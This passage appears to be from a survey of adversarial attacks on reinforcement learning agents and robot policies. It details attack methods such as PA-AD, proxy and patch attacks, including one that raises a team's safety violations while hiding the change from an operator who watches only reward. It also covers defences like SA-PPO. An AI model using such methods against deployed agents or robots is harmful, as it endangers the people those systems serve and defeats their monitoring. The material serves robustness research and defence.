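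3. The victim acts on this altered observation, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
4. The algorithm stores s, Δ, −r and s′.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the adversary so that changes followed by a low total reward for the victim become more likely. The loop then starts again.

This method needs only the ability to run the victim and see its rewards, whereas MAD and RS need the victim's gradients. However, it takes a great deal of trial and error. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks because training may stop well short of the worst case. For each victim, they reduced this risk by training 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings and reporting the one that lowered the return most.

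In tests on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, RS made the robots stop moving forward, which left a small positive return. The learned adversary made them run the wrong way.

### PA-AD: a planner on top of FGSM

This direct method is hard to use against an agent that plays from images, because the adversary's output is as large as the observation. An adversary for a standard Atari agent must learn to set 28,224 numbers at every step, guided only by the score, and most of these settings have almost no effect on what the victim does.

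Sun and colleagues' method, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), avoids this by noting that an altered observation matters only through the action it causes. They divide the work between a "director", trained by reinforcement learning, and an "actor", which involves no learning and has nothing to do with the actor in actor-critic training. Against a DQN, each step works as follows:

1. The director sees the true state and names the action â that the victim should take.
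2. The actor computes the gradient of J = π(â|ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a|ŝ), the lead of the named action over its best rival, using softmax probabilities.
3. It takes one FGSM step, ŝ = s + ε·sign(∇J).
4. The victim acts on ŝ, and the director receives the negative of the victim's reward.

In Pong, the director chooses among only six actions. FGSM then computes the perturbation to the 28,224 pixel values using the victim's weights, so PA-AD is a white-box attack.

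If the victim draws its actions at random, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities, such as from the first action to the third. Ideally, the actor would shift them as far as possible in exactly that direction, but this is hard to compute, so it maximises the size of the shift plus λ times the cosine similarity between the shift and the direction. Values of λ from 0.2 to 5 gave similar results. For robots, whose actions are continuous, the director chooses a target action and the actor brings the victim's output as close to it as possible.

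The director has to learn only which way to push the victim's action probabilities, not how far. Sun and colleagues prove that if the attacker gradually shifts these probabilities in one state in a fixed direction, the victim's value either keeps rising, keeps falling or stays the same. So if a small push helps the attacker, the largest possible push in that direction helps at least as much.

PA-AD's optimality theorem follows from this. For any environment, any fixed victim policy and any budget ε, the best possible director and the actor together produce the worst possible adversary. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states and assumes that the actor solves its problem exactly and that the director has found its best policy. One FGSM step solves the actor's problem only approximately, and training on a large task rarely guarantees the best director policy. The theorem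 therefore shows that PA-AD has the right objective, but doesn't guarantee that it will find the worst possible adversary in practice.

In tasks small enough to check, PA-AD comes close to the worst case. In MountainCar, where a car has to drive out of a valley and the lowest possible return is −200, PA-AD lowered a DQN's return to −199.45. The direct adversary lowered it only to −128 after the same number of training steps. The observation in MountainCar has just two numbers, so its size cannot fully explain PA-AD's advantage. Sun and colleagues point out that rewards in MountainCar are sparse, so an attacker that explores at random rarely learns anything, whereas PA-AD searches only among changes that push the policy as far as possible.

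### Undefended game players

Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on ordinary DQN agents over 1,000 episodes per game. The two learned adversaries trained for the same number of steps. The table gives average returns for five of the seven games.

| Game | ε | No attack | Random noise | MinBest (FGSM) | Lowest Q | MAD | Direct learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
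| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

MinBest and PA-AD both take a single FGSM step of the same size, so the gap between their results comes entirely from the step's objective. In Pong, the agent lost by 10 points under MinBest and got the lowest possible score under PA-AD. The direct adversary hardly did better than random noise in any of these games, even though its theoretical guarantee is as good as PA-AD's.

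Planning ahead does not always make an attack much stronger. In Freeway, PA-AD's advantage over MinBest was 3 points. In Seaquest, a ten-step version of MinBest with momentum brought the return down to 2,337, practically the same as PA-AD. In such games, attacking each decision separately may already do close to the most damage possible.

These budgets are also extremely small. A change of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of one brightness level, so it would disappear in an ordinary 8-bit image, as Huang and colleagues' changes would. At one full level, ordinary gradient attacks drive undefended DQN agents to the lowest score in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, so a learned adversary can't lower it further. A learned adversary can do more against agents that sample their actions. In BankHeist, an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, scored 1,228 without an attack, 972 under MinBest and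 436 under PA-AD, with both attacks limited to changes of one brightness level.

To find out why such small changes are enough, Sun and colleagues attacked a Pong DQN and a CIFAR-10 image classifier of similar design. With ε = 0.005 and 100 steps of PGD, they could force a randomly chosen wrong output from the DQN every time, but from the classifier only 15 per cent of the time. They attribute the difference to the training loss. A classifier's loss rewards a wide gap between the right label and the others, while a DQN only has to estimate each Q-value accurately, even if two of them are nearly equal. Pong suits this explanation particularly well, because some of its actions have the same effect and should have nearly equal Q-values anyway.

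PA-AD takes far more computation than FGSM. The director trained on 5 million frames to attack a DQN that had trained on 6 million. An attacker therefore needs long access to a copy of the game and the agent. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider but not for a developer testing an agent, the use Sun and colleagues recommend.

### Undefended simulated robots

The robot tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents earn reward mainly for moving forward. Their observations are short lists of joint positions and speeds instead of images, so the direct adversary has a much easier task. The victims are PPO agents, and each figure is an average over 50 episodes.

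| Robot | Numbers observed | ε | No attack | Random noise | MAD | RS | Direct learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

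Here the order of the attacks matches the theory fairly well. Both learned adversaries do more damage than RS, which estimates consequences, and RS does more than MAD, which only measures the change in action. PA-AD has its largest lead on Ant, where its director chooses commands for only eight motors while the direct adversary must set 111 numbers.

HalfCheetah is the exception, with the direct adversary ahead by about 300 points. That gap is no larger than the typical variation between single episodes, but it is several times the uncertainty of an average over 50 episodes, so the choice of episodes is unlikely to explain it. Another round of training might still change it. The direct adversary may do better because it can produce any observation within the budget, while PA-AD can use only those that an FGSM step reaches. The direct adversary was also the best of 100 to 200 candidates, while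 PA-AD was the best of 50.

Such searches matter because most learned adversaries fail. On Walker, Sun and colleagues trained both direct and PA-AD adversaries with 216 combinations of settings. Only one direct adversary lowered the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to normal. About a tenth of the PA-AD adversaries lowered it to below 1,000, and another tenth to between 1,000 and 2,000. Someone who trained a single direct adversary would very probably have concluded, wrongly, that the agent was robust.

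An attack can thus prove that an agent's return can fall to a given level, but a failed attack does not prove that it can't fall further. For example, agents trained to act smoothly did well against earlier attacks but much worse against PA-AD in some tasks. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with memory against the learned adversary.

### Attacking the action distribution or the safety cost

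Some later attacks change the objective instead of planning further ahead. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, start from a weakness of PGD against agents that act at random. The usual version samples one action and pushes the policy away from it, so the gradient depends on the luck of the draw, and the agent may have other actions that are just as good. Their attack, DAPGD, runs PGD on the Bhattacharyya distance between the normal and the attacked action distributions,

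−ln ∫ √(π(a|ŝ)·π(a|s)) da,

which is 0 if the two are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks.

They tested it on agents that steer a simulated racing car, with ε = 0.1. For each attack, the table gives the lower of the average rewards at 50 and 100 steps. TPGD, a version of PGD based on KL divergence, was the strongest of the seven other attacks in every task.

| Task | No attack | PGD | TPGD | DAPGD |
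|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Button | 9.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD lowered the reward by an average of 18.67 per cent more than the best alternative. Most of this comes from the Button task, where the difference was 45 per cent. In the other two tasks it was about 5 and 6 per cent.

The new objective is also closer to MAD's than it looks. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is one eighth of the expression that MAD maximises, so the two attacks have the same gradient signs and the same best observation. They can differ only if the covariance changes with the agent's observation. Duan and colleagues found their distance more effective than KL divergence in the Button task, so either the covariance does change or the difference is noise. They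 did not test MAD, RS or a learned adversary, and DAPGD is myopic.

Return can also be the wrong measure of harm. A delivery robot that cuts through a crowd may arrive early and earn a high reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) therefore attacks the safety cost, a separate count of violations that the agents have learned to keep below a limit. The attacker alters the observations of a few agents in a team to raise this cost while leaving the reward almost unchanged, so that an operator who monitors only the reward does not notice the attack.

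In a team, the effects of separate errors do not simply add up. Suppose that two robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. If either one goes ahead while the other waits, nothing happens, but if both go ahead, they collide. An attacker who considered each robot separately would see no gain from either change. Zhu and colleagues' MinMax attack therefore chooses the compromised agents' actions together. It also allows for teammates that might swerve to prevent an accident, by solving

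max over a_M of min over v_U of Q(s, a_M, a_U + v_U),

where a_M stands for the actions of the compromised agents, a_U for the normal actions of the others and v_U for a limited correction to them. Q estimates the future safety cost. The attacker thus looks for actions that remain dangerous even after the best correction. A second stage uses gradients to find observations, within ε of the truth, that bring the compromised agents' actions close to these targets.

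The work is divided as in PA-AD, except that a critic rather than a trained director chooses the target actions. The critic's estimates are for agents that are not under attack, so the choice does not account for later perturbations. Zhu and colleagues report that MinMax caused higher safety costs than the observation attacks they compared it with, while the reward stayed near normal.

They also prove an upper limit on the added cost. The limit is proportional to ε and to the square of the number of compromised agents, so they infer that compromising more agents may be more dangerous than altering each one's observations more strongly. The actual cost, however, could grow much more slowly than the limit.

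## Robots: attacks without access to the policy network

An outsider attacking a deployed robot rarely has its network weights, which PA-AD needs, or enough time with the robot to train an adversary against it. The attacker is more likely to get access to the data sent from the robot's sensors to its controller. Inkawhich, Chen and Li give an example in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A vehicle sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, where the agent chooses an action, and the command returns through a separate channel. Someone who breaks into the camera link can read and change the images, but may not see the actions or rewards and cannot practise in the vehicle's environment.

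### Learning from what the agent does

Inkawhich and colleagues replace the victim with a proxy, a network that they train on whatever the attacker can intercept:

| Attacker sees | Proxy learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Frames only | The next frame |
| Frames and rewards | The discounted reward still to come |
| Frames and actions | The agent's action |

They then compute FGSM changes on the proxy and add them to the frames of DQN and PPO agents playing four Atari games. They expect a network that learns a related task to rely on the same parts of the image as the victim, so a change that disturbs one should also disturb the other.

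If the frame and reward proxies used their own predictions as labels, the loss and its gradient would be zero. Inkawhich and colleagues add a small constant to the prediction and use the result as the label. Raising the loss then pushes the prediction down, away from the label. The attack thus looks for changes that lower the predicted reward or darken the predicted frame, neither of which is directly about the agent's action.

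The action proxy did about as much damage as a surrogate agent trained in the game itself, like those Huang and colleagues used. The reward proxy generally needed larger changes. The frame proxy was usually weaker still, but it roughly matched the others in Breakout, where the next frame is fully predictable and the paddle's movement reveals the agent's action.

Small random noise alone hurt ordinary agents in these experiments, so Inkawhich and colleagues attacked only agents that had trained with noise. This makes it much more likely that the damage came from the direction of the changes. They also found that an iterated version of FGSM with momentum did no better than the single step, probably because repeated steps fit the change too closely to the proxy. An attack that is stronger when it uses the victim's own gradients can therefore lose its advantage when it has to transfer from a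 proxy.

### Inferring a safety rule from safe behaviour

In *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attack simulated robots that must obey a safety rule. The victims learned with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that penalises safety violations to keep their total below a limit. The attacker doesn't know the rule or the victim's gradients, but it has recordings of 100 episodes of the victim's normal behaviour, including the rewards, and can practise in the same environment. For a real robot, that practice would probably require a good simulator.

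The attack has four stages:

1. Train a surrogate policy and a constraint network ψ in alternation. The surrogate tries to earn as much reward as the victim without a higher score from ψ. The network ψ learns to give high scores to behaviour that the surrogate shows and the victim avoids.
2. Train a dynamics model f̂ on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. At each control step, search for a change δ, with no value above ε, that makes the surrogate choose an action leading to a state with a high score. The search is PGD without a random start.
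4. Add δ to the victim's observation and let the victim act.

The first stage is like inferring a rule from an opportunity that a robot passes up. If the robot could arrive sooner by cutting across a lawn but never does, there is probably a rule against it. A rule that never keeps the robot from earning more reward would be much harder to infer.

Fan and colleagues state the aim of the third stage as

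max over δ of ψ(f̂(s, π(s + δ))),

where π is the surrogate. Their printed algorithm instead uses the gradient of ψ(f̂(s + δ, π(s + δ))), which treats the false observation as the robot's real state. Zhang and colleagues corrected the same mistake in Pattanaik and colleagues' attack. Part of the search may then go into making the false state look dangerous, which does nothing to the real robot. The paper's feasibility theorem has a similar gap. It proves that a high score from an accurate ψ implies a true violation at the false state, but the robot is somewhere else. The case for the attack therefore rests on the experiments.

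The table gives average safety costs per episode. Ant is the four-legged robot from the previous section, and Ball is a rolling sphere. All four baseline attacks use the victim's gradients. Two are versions of FGSM and PGD guided by its critic, the third raises the predicted reward, and the fourth raises the predicted safety cost.

| Task | Safety rule | No attack | Fan and colleagues' attack | Baselines |
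|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, position | stay on one side of a line | 77.9 | about 500 (ε = 0.1) | below 150 |
| Ant, speed | at most 0.75 | 23.6 | above 65 (ε = 0.1) | below 40 |
| Ball, straight run | stay in a lane, at most 2.5 m/s | 146.0 | about 180 (ε = 0.2) | best about equal |
| Ball, circle | stay inside a boundary | 0.0 | about 70 (ε = 0.2) | weaker ones clearly lower |

In both Ant tasks, the attacker with less knowledge did more damage, but the comparison is too limited to show that the victim's gradients are useless. It omits MAD, RS and learned adversaries, and its baselines rely on the victim's critics, which had already proved unreliable for guiding attacks on PPO robots.

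The surrogate did not have to behave like the victim. The attack worked in the circle task even though the surrogate earned a reward of 534 and incurred a safety cost of 118, while the victim earned 92 and incurred no safety cost. This agrees with Inkawhich and colleagues' finding that a proxy can be useful without copying the agent.

Violation rates, the share of episodes in which the cost exceeds its limit, are harder to interpret because some victims were unsafe even without an attack. The Ant speed agent, for example, already averaged a cost of 23.6 against a limit of 20. Fan and colleagues report violation rates for a side experiment in which the attack on predicted safety cost used the learned constraint instead of the true one. Every episode of the Ant speed task exceeded the limit at every budget, but the average cost was only 23.1 to 25.3. In the circle task, where the victim started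 from zero, the rate was 0.7 per cent at ε = 0.3, compared with 6.0 per cent for the true constraint.

Fan and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much cost a given ε can add, and suggest using it to choose the budget. This limit can rule out budgets that are too small, but it cannot guarantee that a larger one will succeed.

### A printed patch in front of a toy robot

In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) carried out what they believe was the first attack on a physical robot controlled by reinforcement learning. The robot was an Anki Vector, a small toy that a DQN agent steered around a closed playground. The agent could move it forward, turn it left or turn it right, and had learned from a reward of 3 for moving forward and −10 for a collision.

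Pan and colleagues printed a pattern and placed part of it in the robot's view. Printers shift colours, cameras add noise, and nobody can mount a sheet of paper exactly where planned. They therefore optimised the pattern over random crops, rotations, and changes in brightness and contrast, so that any piece of it would push the robot towards its worst action.

One version of the attack used the network's gradients, while the second only queried the agent, as a customer with a copy of the product could. The second version estimated a gradient by raising and lowering one pixel at a time and comparing the outputs, which takes 2 × 84 × 84 = 14,112 queries for an 84 × 84 image. To save queries, Pan and colleagues began with randomly chosen pixels, kept those with a large effect, and tested their neighbours next. In a driving simulator, this took about 1,200 to 6,000 queries per image.

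They tested the patch in five positions and from 50 viewing angles between −60 and 60 degrees. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Gradient | Front | Left | Right | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55 | 33 | 37 | 42 | 48 |
| Estimated | 50 | 29 | 31 | 33 | 38 |

The attack's success rate fell by only 4 to 10 percentage points when the attacker lost access to the network, and by up to 22 when the patch was moved away from the front. But Pan and colleagues report no test with a blank sheet or a random pattern, and an agent trained in one small playground might react badly to any unfamiliar object. The rates also appear to count single decisions, so they do not show how often the robot would have crashed.

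### Computing the change in time

An attacker has little time to compute changes while a robot is moving, so in simulated tests Pan and colleagues averaged the gradients from the first few frames and added the resulting change to every later frame. In the driving simulator, with ε = 0.05, a change estimated from ten frames cut an agent's reward from 571 to 9.4. With random noise, the agent earned 582.

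Using the 20% of the first 60 frames in which the Q-values varied most lowered the reward to 30, while using the 20% in which they varied least lowered it only to 303. Selecting frames by variance also catches states with four good actions and one disastrous one, which Lin and colleagues' rule tends to miss.

Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured whether such attacks are fast enough to use during a game. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and after a DQN agent has chosen its action, about 16.3 milliseconds remain before the next frame. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds, so ten PGD steps would take about 13 milliseconds and just fit. Against the PPO agent, one step took 2.1 milliseconds, so ten would take about 21 milliseconds and miss the next frame. Averaging gradients over the first frames of a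 Pong game took 5 to 7 seconds, so the attacker would have to pause the game or start the attack late.

FGSM is fast enough, but it changes the whole stack of frames, so the attacker would have to rewrite earlier frames in the agent's memory. Tekgul and colleagues rule this out as unrealistic, since an attacker with that access could ruin the agent's performance without an adversarial perturbation.

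Their own attack prepares one perturbation in advance. The attacker records an episode and keeps the states in which the agent's preferences among actions are strongest. The attacker then goes through these states and, whenever the current perturbation doesn't change the agent's action, adds the smallest further change that does, within the budget. The process stops when the perturbation changes the action in 95 per cent of the states or after a maximum number of rounds. For the Pong DQN, this took between half a minute and a little over two minutes on average, depending on the version. Adding the finished perturbation to a frame takes 0.027 milliseconds.

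One version has a separate change for each of the four positions in the stack, and the other uses the same change for all four. The second suits agents whose successive stacks overlap, because each frame then passes through every position. With ε = 0.01, the first version lowered the Pong DQN's score from 21 to −21 and the second lowered it to −19.8, almost the same as FGSM did.

A fixed perturbation can also defeat a defence that stops FGSM. Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from the previous three and checks whether the agent prefers the same action on the predicted and actual frames. It restored the Pong agent's score to 21 under FGSM, but only to 0.7 and 0.4 under the two precomputed attacks, probably because the earlier frames contain the same disturbance and so the prediction is no longer a clean reference. The defence did better in Freeway, where the agent scored 22.9 and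 25.8 under these attacks, compared with a normal score of 34.

### Simpler attacks and faulty sensors

An attacker who controls a robot's sensor feed may not need even a fast gradient-based attack, since replaying an old recording could cause a crash. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) points out that in natural environments, one agent can usually change what another sees only through its own actions. Pan and colleagues suggest that changes to a robot's surroundings, such as to the condition of a road, may be a more realistic danger because they require no access to its software.

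Small perturbations are harder to notice than a replaced video. This helps an attacker who can reach the camera link but not the controller, but only if someone is checking the feed. Few robots are likely to face such an attacker.

Sensor error is still the stronger justification for these tests. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, note that an agent's sensors may not be precise enough to perceive the state correctly. A bounded attack then represents the worst error within the sensor's tolerance.

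That worst case is a better guide to the effect of random errors when the agent has fewer inputs. For a linear score, the worst-case change has 168 times the effect of random errors of the same size on an Atari agent's pixels, but only 10.5 times on Ant's 111 readings and 3.3 times on Hopper's 11. Independent errors can therefore come fairly close to the worst case in a few joint sensors, but almost never in a camera image. In Pan and colleagues' driving simulator, random noise did no harm, while a computed change within the same size limit ruined the agent's driving.

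Real faults are often not independent, however. A miscalibrated sensor adds the same error at every step, much like a precomputed perturbation, so a fixed worst-case change may model a fault better than one recomputed each time. Glare or a blocked lens can change pixels by far more than a small ε, so passing a test with bounded perturbations doesn't show that a policy can handle them.

### Patches against robots that follow instructions

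Vision-language-action models take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Recent attacks on them mainly use visible patches, which require no access to the sensor feed. An early study, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), looked for patches that make the robot's action as different as possible from its normal one, the same objective as MAD. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) instead disrupt the match between the model's internal representations of the image and the instruction. Their attack requires no prior knowledge of the model's architecture or the robot arm.

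The attacker does not need to see the whole task either. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, optimise a patch on the first frames of a run and leave it unchanged for the rest, which can last hundreds of steps. They place the patch where the model's attention is strongest. It draws attention away from the objects named in the instruction and alters the arm's path. When the patch was optimised on 40 frames, 72 to 90 per cent of simulated episodes failed, depending on the group of tasks. With ten frames, the range was 33 to 83 per cent. The attack still uses information from inside the model.

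These percentages include episodes that would have failed anyway. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) makes the comparison that Pan and colleagues' experiment lacked. In simulation, the model OpenVLA failed 23.5 per cent of the time without a patch and 39.5 per cent with an ordinary one. An optimised patch raised the failure rate to 86.0 per cent with black-box access and 100 per cent with white-box access, so the pattern did much more harm than the mere presence of an unfamiliar object.

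Such patterns also transfer between models. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), patches optimised on a different model made the variant OpenVLA-oft fail in 94 to 100 per cent of episodes, while random patches made it fail in 10 to 32 per cent, depending on the tasks.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports a test on a physical arm putting a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an adversarial patch and in 5 of 20 with one. The defence checks whether the robot's position in the image matches its joint readings. It detected the attack in all 20 trials, and the arm completed the task in 16 of them. A patch on a table cannot change the joint readings, but an attacker who can alter everything the agent observes, as in Fan and colleagues' threat model, might be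 able to change both the image and the readings.

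## Training agents to act smoothly: a defence and its retests

Adversarial training is the standard defence for image classifiers, so researchers soon tried it on agents. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that it can destroy an agent's ability to do its task. Without an attack, their ordinary PPO agent for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earned a return of 3,168. An agent trained with attacked observations at half of its steps earned 174, and one trained with them at every step earned 6. Neither of these two agents became robust to attacks. Under the most damaging of five attacks, the ordinary agent earned 734, while the agent attacked at half of its training steps earned 42.

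Attacking a classifier during training changes neither an image's label nor which images come next. An agent collects its own data, so an attack that makes Hopper fall also ends the episode, and the agent misses the experience of hopping. Suppose that a hop takes 20 correct actions in a row and the attack causes an error at one step in ten. Only 12 per cent of attempts then succeed (0.9²⁰), so the agent rarely receives the reward it should learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. If the attack always makes it fall off, more training will not help.

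The strength of the attack cannot be the whole explanation, however. Zhang and colleagues trained with a critic attack, which looks for an observation with a low estimated value. The attack lowered the return of an already trained Walker agent only from 4,620 to 4,589, yet an agent that trained with it half the time earned −11. Another likely cause is that the agent sees a false observation ŝ, but its reward depends on what its action does in the true state s. The update then uses that reward to change how the agent acts when it really is in ŝ. The false observations also keep changing because the critic is still learning. Zhang and colleagues did not test these causes separately. Kos and Song's retraining in Pong may have gone better because their agent could already play.

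### When acting at random is safer

Without an attacker, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any other policy from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that observation attacks remove this guarantee. Their proof uses the three-state game in which a random policy does far better under attack than the normal one. The states form a circle, and in each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 point for leaving state 1 and 1 point for every step it stays in state 2 or 3. With γ = 0.99, a point at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker may show the agent any of the three states, and the table gives each policy's value under the worst attack.

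| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 (best without an attack) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Any deterministic policy that takes different actions in different states earns nothing, because the attacker can always show a state that triggers the wrong action. Of the other two deterministic policies, always staying does worse than tossing a coin when starting from state 1, and always moving does worse from every starting state.

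The game also has no memoryless policy that is best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, so it could never move when shown either of them. It also could not move when shown state 1, since the attacker could show it state 1 at any time. But then it would earn nothing from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50. If the game always starts in the same state, however, some memoryless policy achieves the highest possible value from there.

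*On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by limiting the attacker to changes that leave the best action the same. The best policy without an attack is then also the best one under attack. The three-state game does not meet this condition, since the attacker can swap states that require opposite actions. Li and colleagues consider the condition realistic for most practical tasks, but it excludes some important errors. For example, a small sensor error can change the best action when a car is near the distance at which it must start braking.

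### A bound on the loss

Even if no policy is best everywhere, an agent can limit its losses by reacting little to small changes in its observations. Zhang and colleagues proved that, from any state,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · max D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), where α = 2·(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)·R_max.

Here V is the policy's value without an attack, Ṽ is its value under the worst attack, and R_max is the size of the largest possible reward. The total variation distance D_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of actions. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The maximum is taken over every state s and every observation ŝ that the attacker may show the agent in that state.

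With γ = 0.99, α is 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.0001) × R_max, or about 19,800 times the largest reward. But the discounted return lies between −100 and 100 times the largest reward, so no attack can lower it by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the attack changes the action distribution by less than 200/19,800, about 1 per cent, in every state. For a DQN, D_TV is 1 if any permitted observation changes an action, so the bound is informative only if the attack can never change an action.

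The bound is so loose because it must hold for the worst possible task. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of changing the agent's choice at each step, it has a 63 per cent chance of changing at least one choice in 100 steps. In some tasks, a single wrong choice ruins everything that follows, but a walking robot can usually recover from a slightly wrong movement. The theorem gives a reason to penalise changes in action, but it doesn't show that a realistic penalty will protect an agent.

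### From the bound to a training penalty

Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with KL divergence, using the inequality D_TV ≤ √(KL/2). For the normal distributions of a PPO agent, with mean action μ and a fixed covariance Σ, the KL divergence is half the quantity that the MAD attack maximises. They also replace the maximum over all states with a sum over the states in the training data, which gives the smoothness regulariser

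½ Σₛ max over ŝ of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

Their method, SA-PPO (SA stands for "state-adversarial"), adds a multiple of this penalty to the usual PPO loss. At each update, the algorithm searches for the observation near each recorded state that changes the action most, then adjusts the network to make that change smaller. The agent still acts on true observations while it collects data, so the search cannot make it fall. But the penalty covers only states the agent reaches in training, and an attack may take the agent to others.

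A controller with one input illustrates the penalty's effect. If its mean action is μ(s) = w·s, an attacker can shift the action by up to |w|ε, and the penalty is ½(wε/σ)², where σ is the standard deviation of the action. With ε = 0.075 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is 4.5 for w = 4 but only 0.28 for w = 1. Training therefore favours a controller that reacts less. This is harmless if the strong reaction was unnecessary, but it lowers the natural return if the robot needs that reaction to keep its balance.

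Zhang and colleagues handle the inner search in two ways. One uses gradient steps with added noise (SGLD), and the other uses convex relaxation, which calculates an upper limit on the change instead of searching for an example. In the table, the first figure is the natural return and the second is the lowest return under five attacks, including MAD and RS.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
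| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Adversarial training, half the steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| SA-PPO, noisy gradient | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

SA-PPO increased the return under attack by a factor of about two or more in every task, with little or no loss of return without an attack. In Humanoid, the return without an attack also improved. That task has 376 inputs and is hard to train, and the penalty may have helped by discouraging erratic behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents of each kind per task, and most SA-PPO agents did better under attack than ordinary ones, so the result isn't due to one lucky run.

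For a DQN, the aim is to keep the best action a* in first place. The penalty for each state is

max{ max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where c is a small positive number. If an attack can put another action 0.3 ahead of a*, the penalty is 0.3. It stops falling once a* leads by at least c at every permitted observation. The table gives natural scores and scores under ten-step PGD with ε = 1/255.

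| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 / −21 | 34 / 0 | 1,308 / 56 |
| Adversarial training, half the frames | 10 / −21 | 25 / 0 | 1,126 / 9 |
| SA-DQN, PGD | 21 / 21 | 34 / 24 | 1,245 / 1,006 |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 21 / 21 | 30 / 30 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

Convex relaxation gave almost complete protection against this attack but lowered the Freeway score by four points. Using 50 PGD steps instead of ten did no further damage. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues also proved that no attack within the budget could change any of the agent's actions in the games it played.

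### One robot under stronger attacks

The PPO results depend more on the choice of attacks, since a robot's continuous action nearly always changes a little. MAD is an especially weak test of SA-PPO because it maximises the same quantity that the training minimised. Sun and colleagues also used attacks that plan ahead to test an SA-PPO agent on the four-legged Ant. The budget was ε = 0.15 for both agents in the table.

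| Attack on Ant | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| MAD | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| RS | 268 | 3,412 |
| Direct learned adversary | −872 | 2,511 |
| PA-AD | −2,580 | −1,296 |

SA-PPO did slightly worse than the ordinary agent under random noise but much better under the other four attacks, so the defence had some effect. Still, the agent was much less robust than the earlier tests suggested. Although it appeared immune to MAD, RS removed a fifth of its natural return, the direct learned adversary removed two-fifths, and PA-AD made it run backwards.

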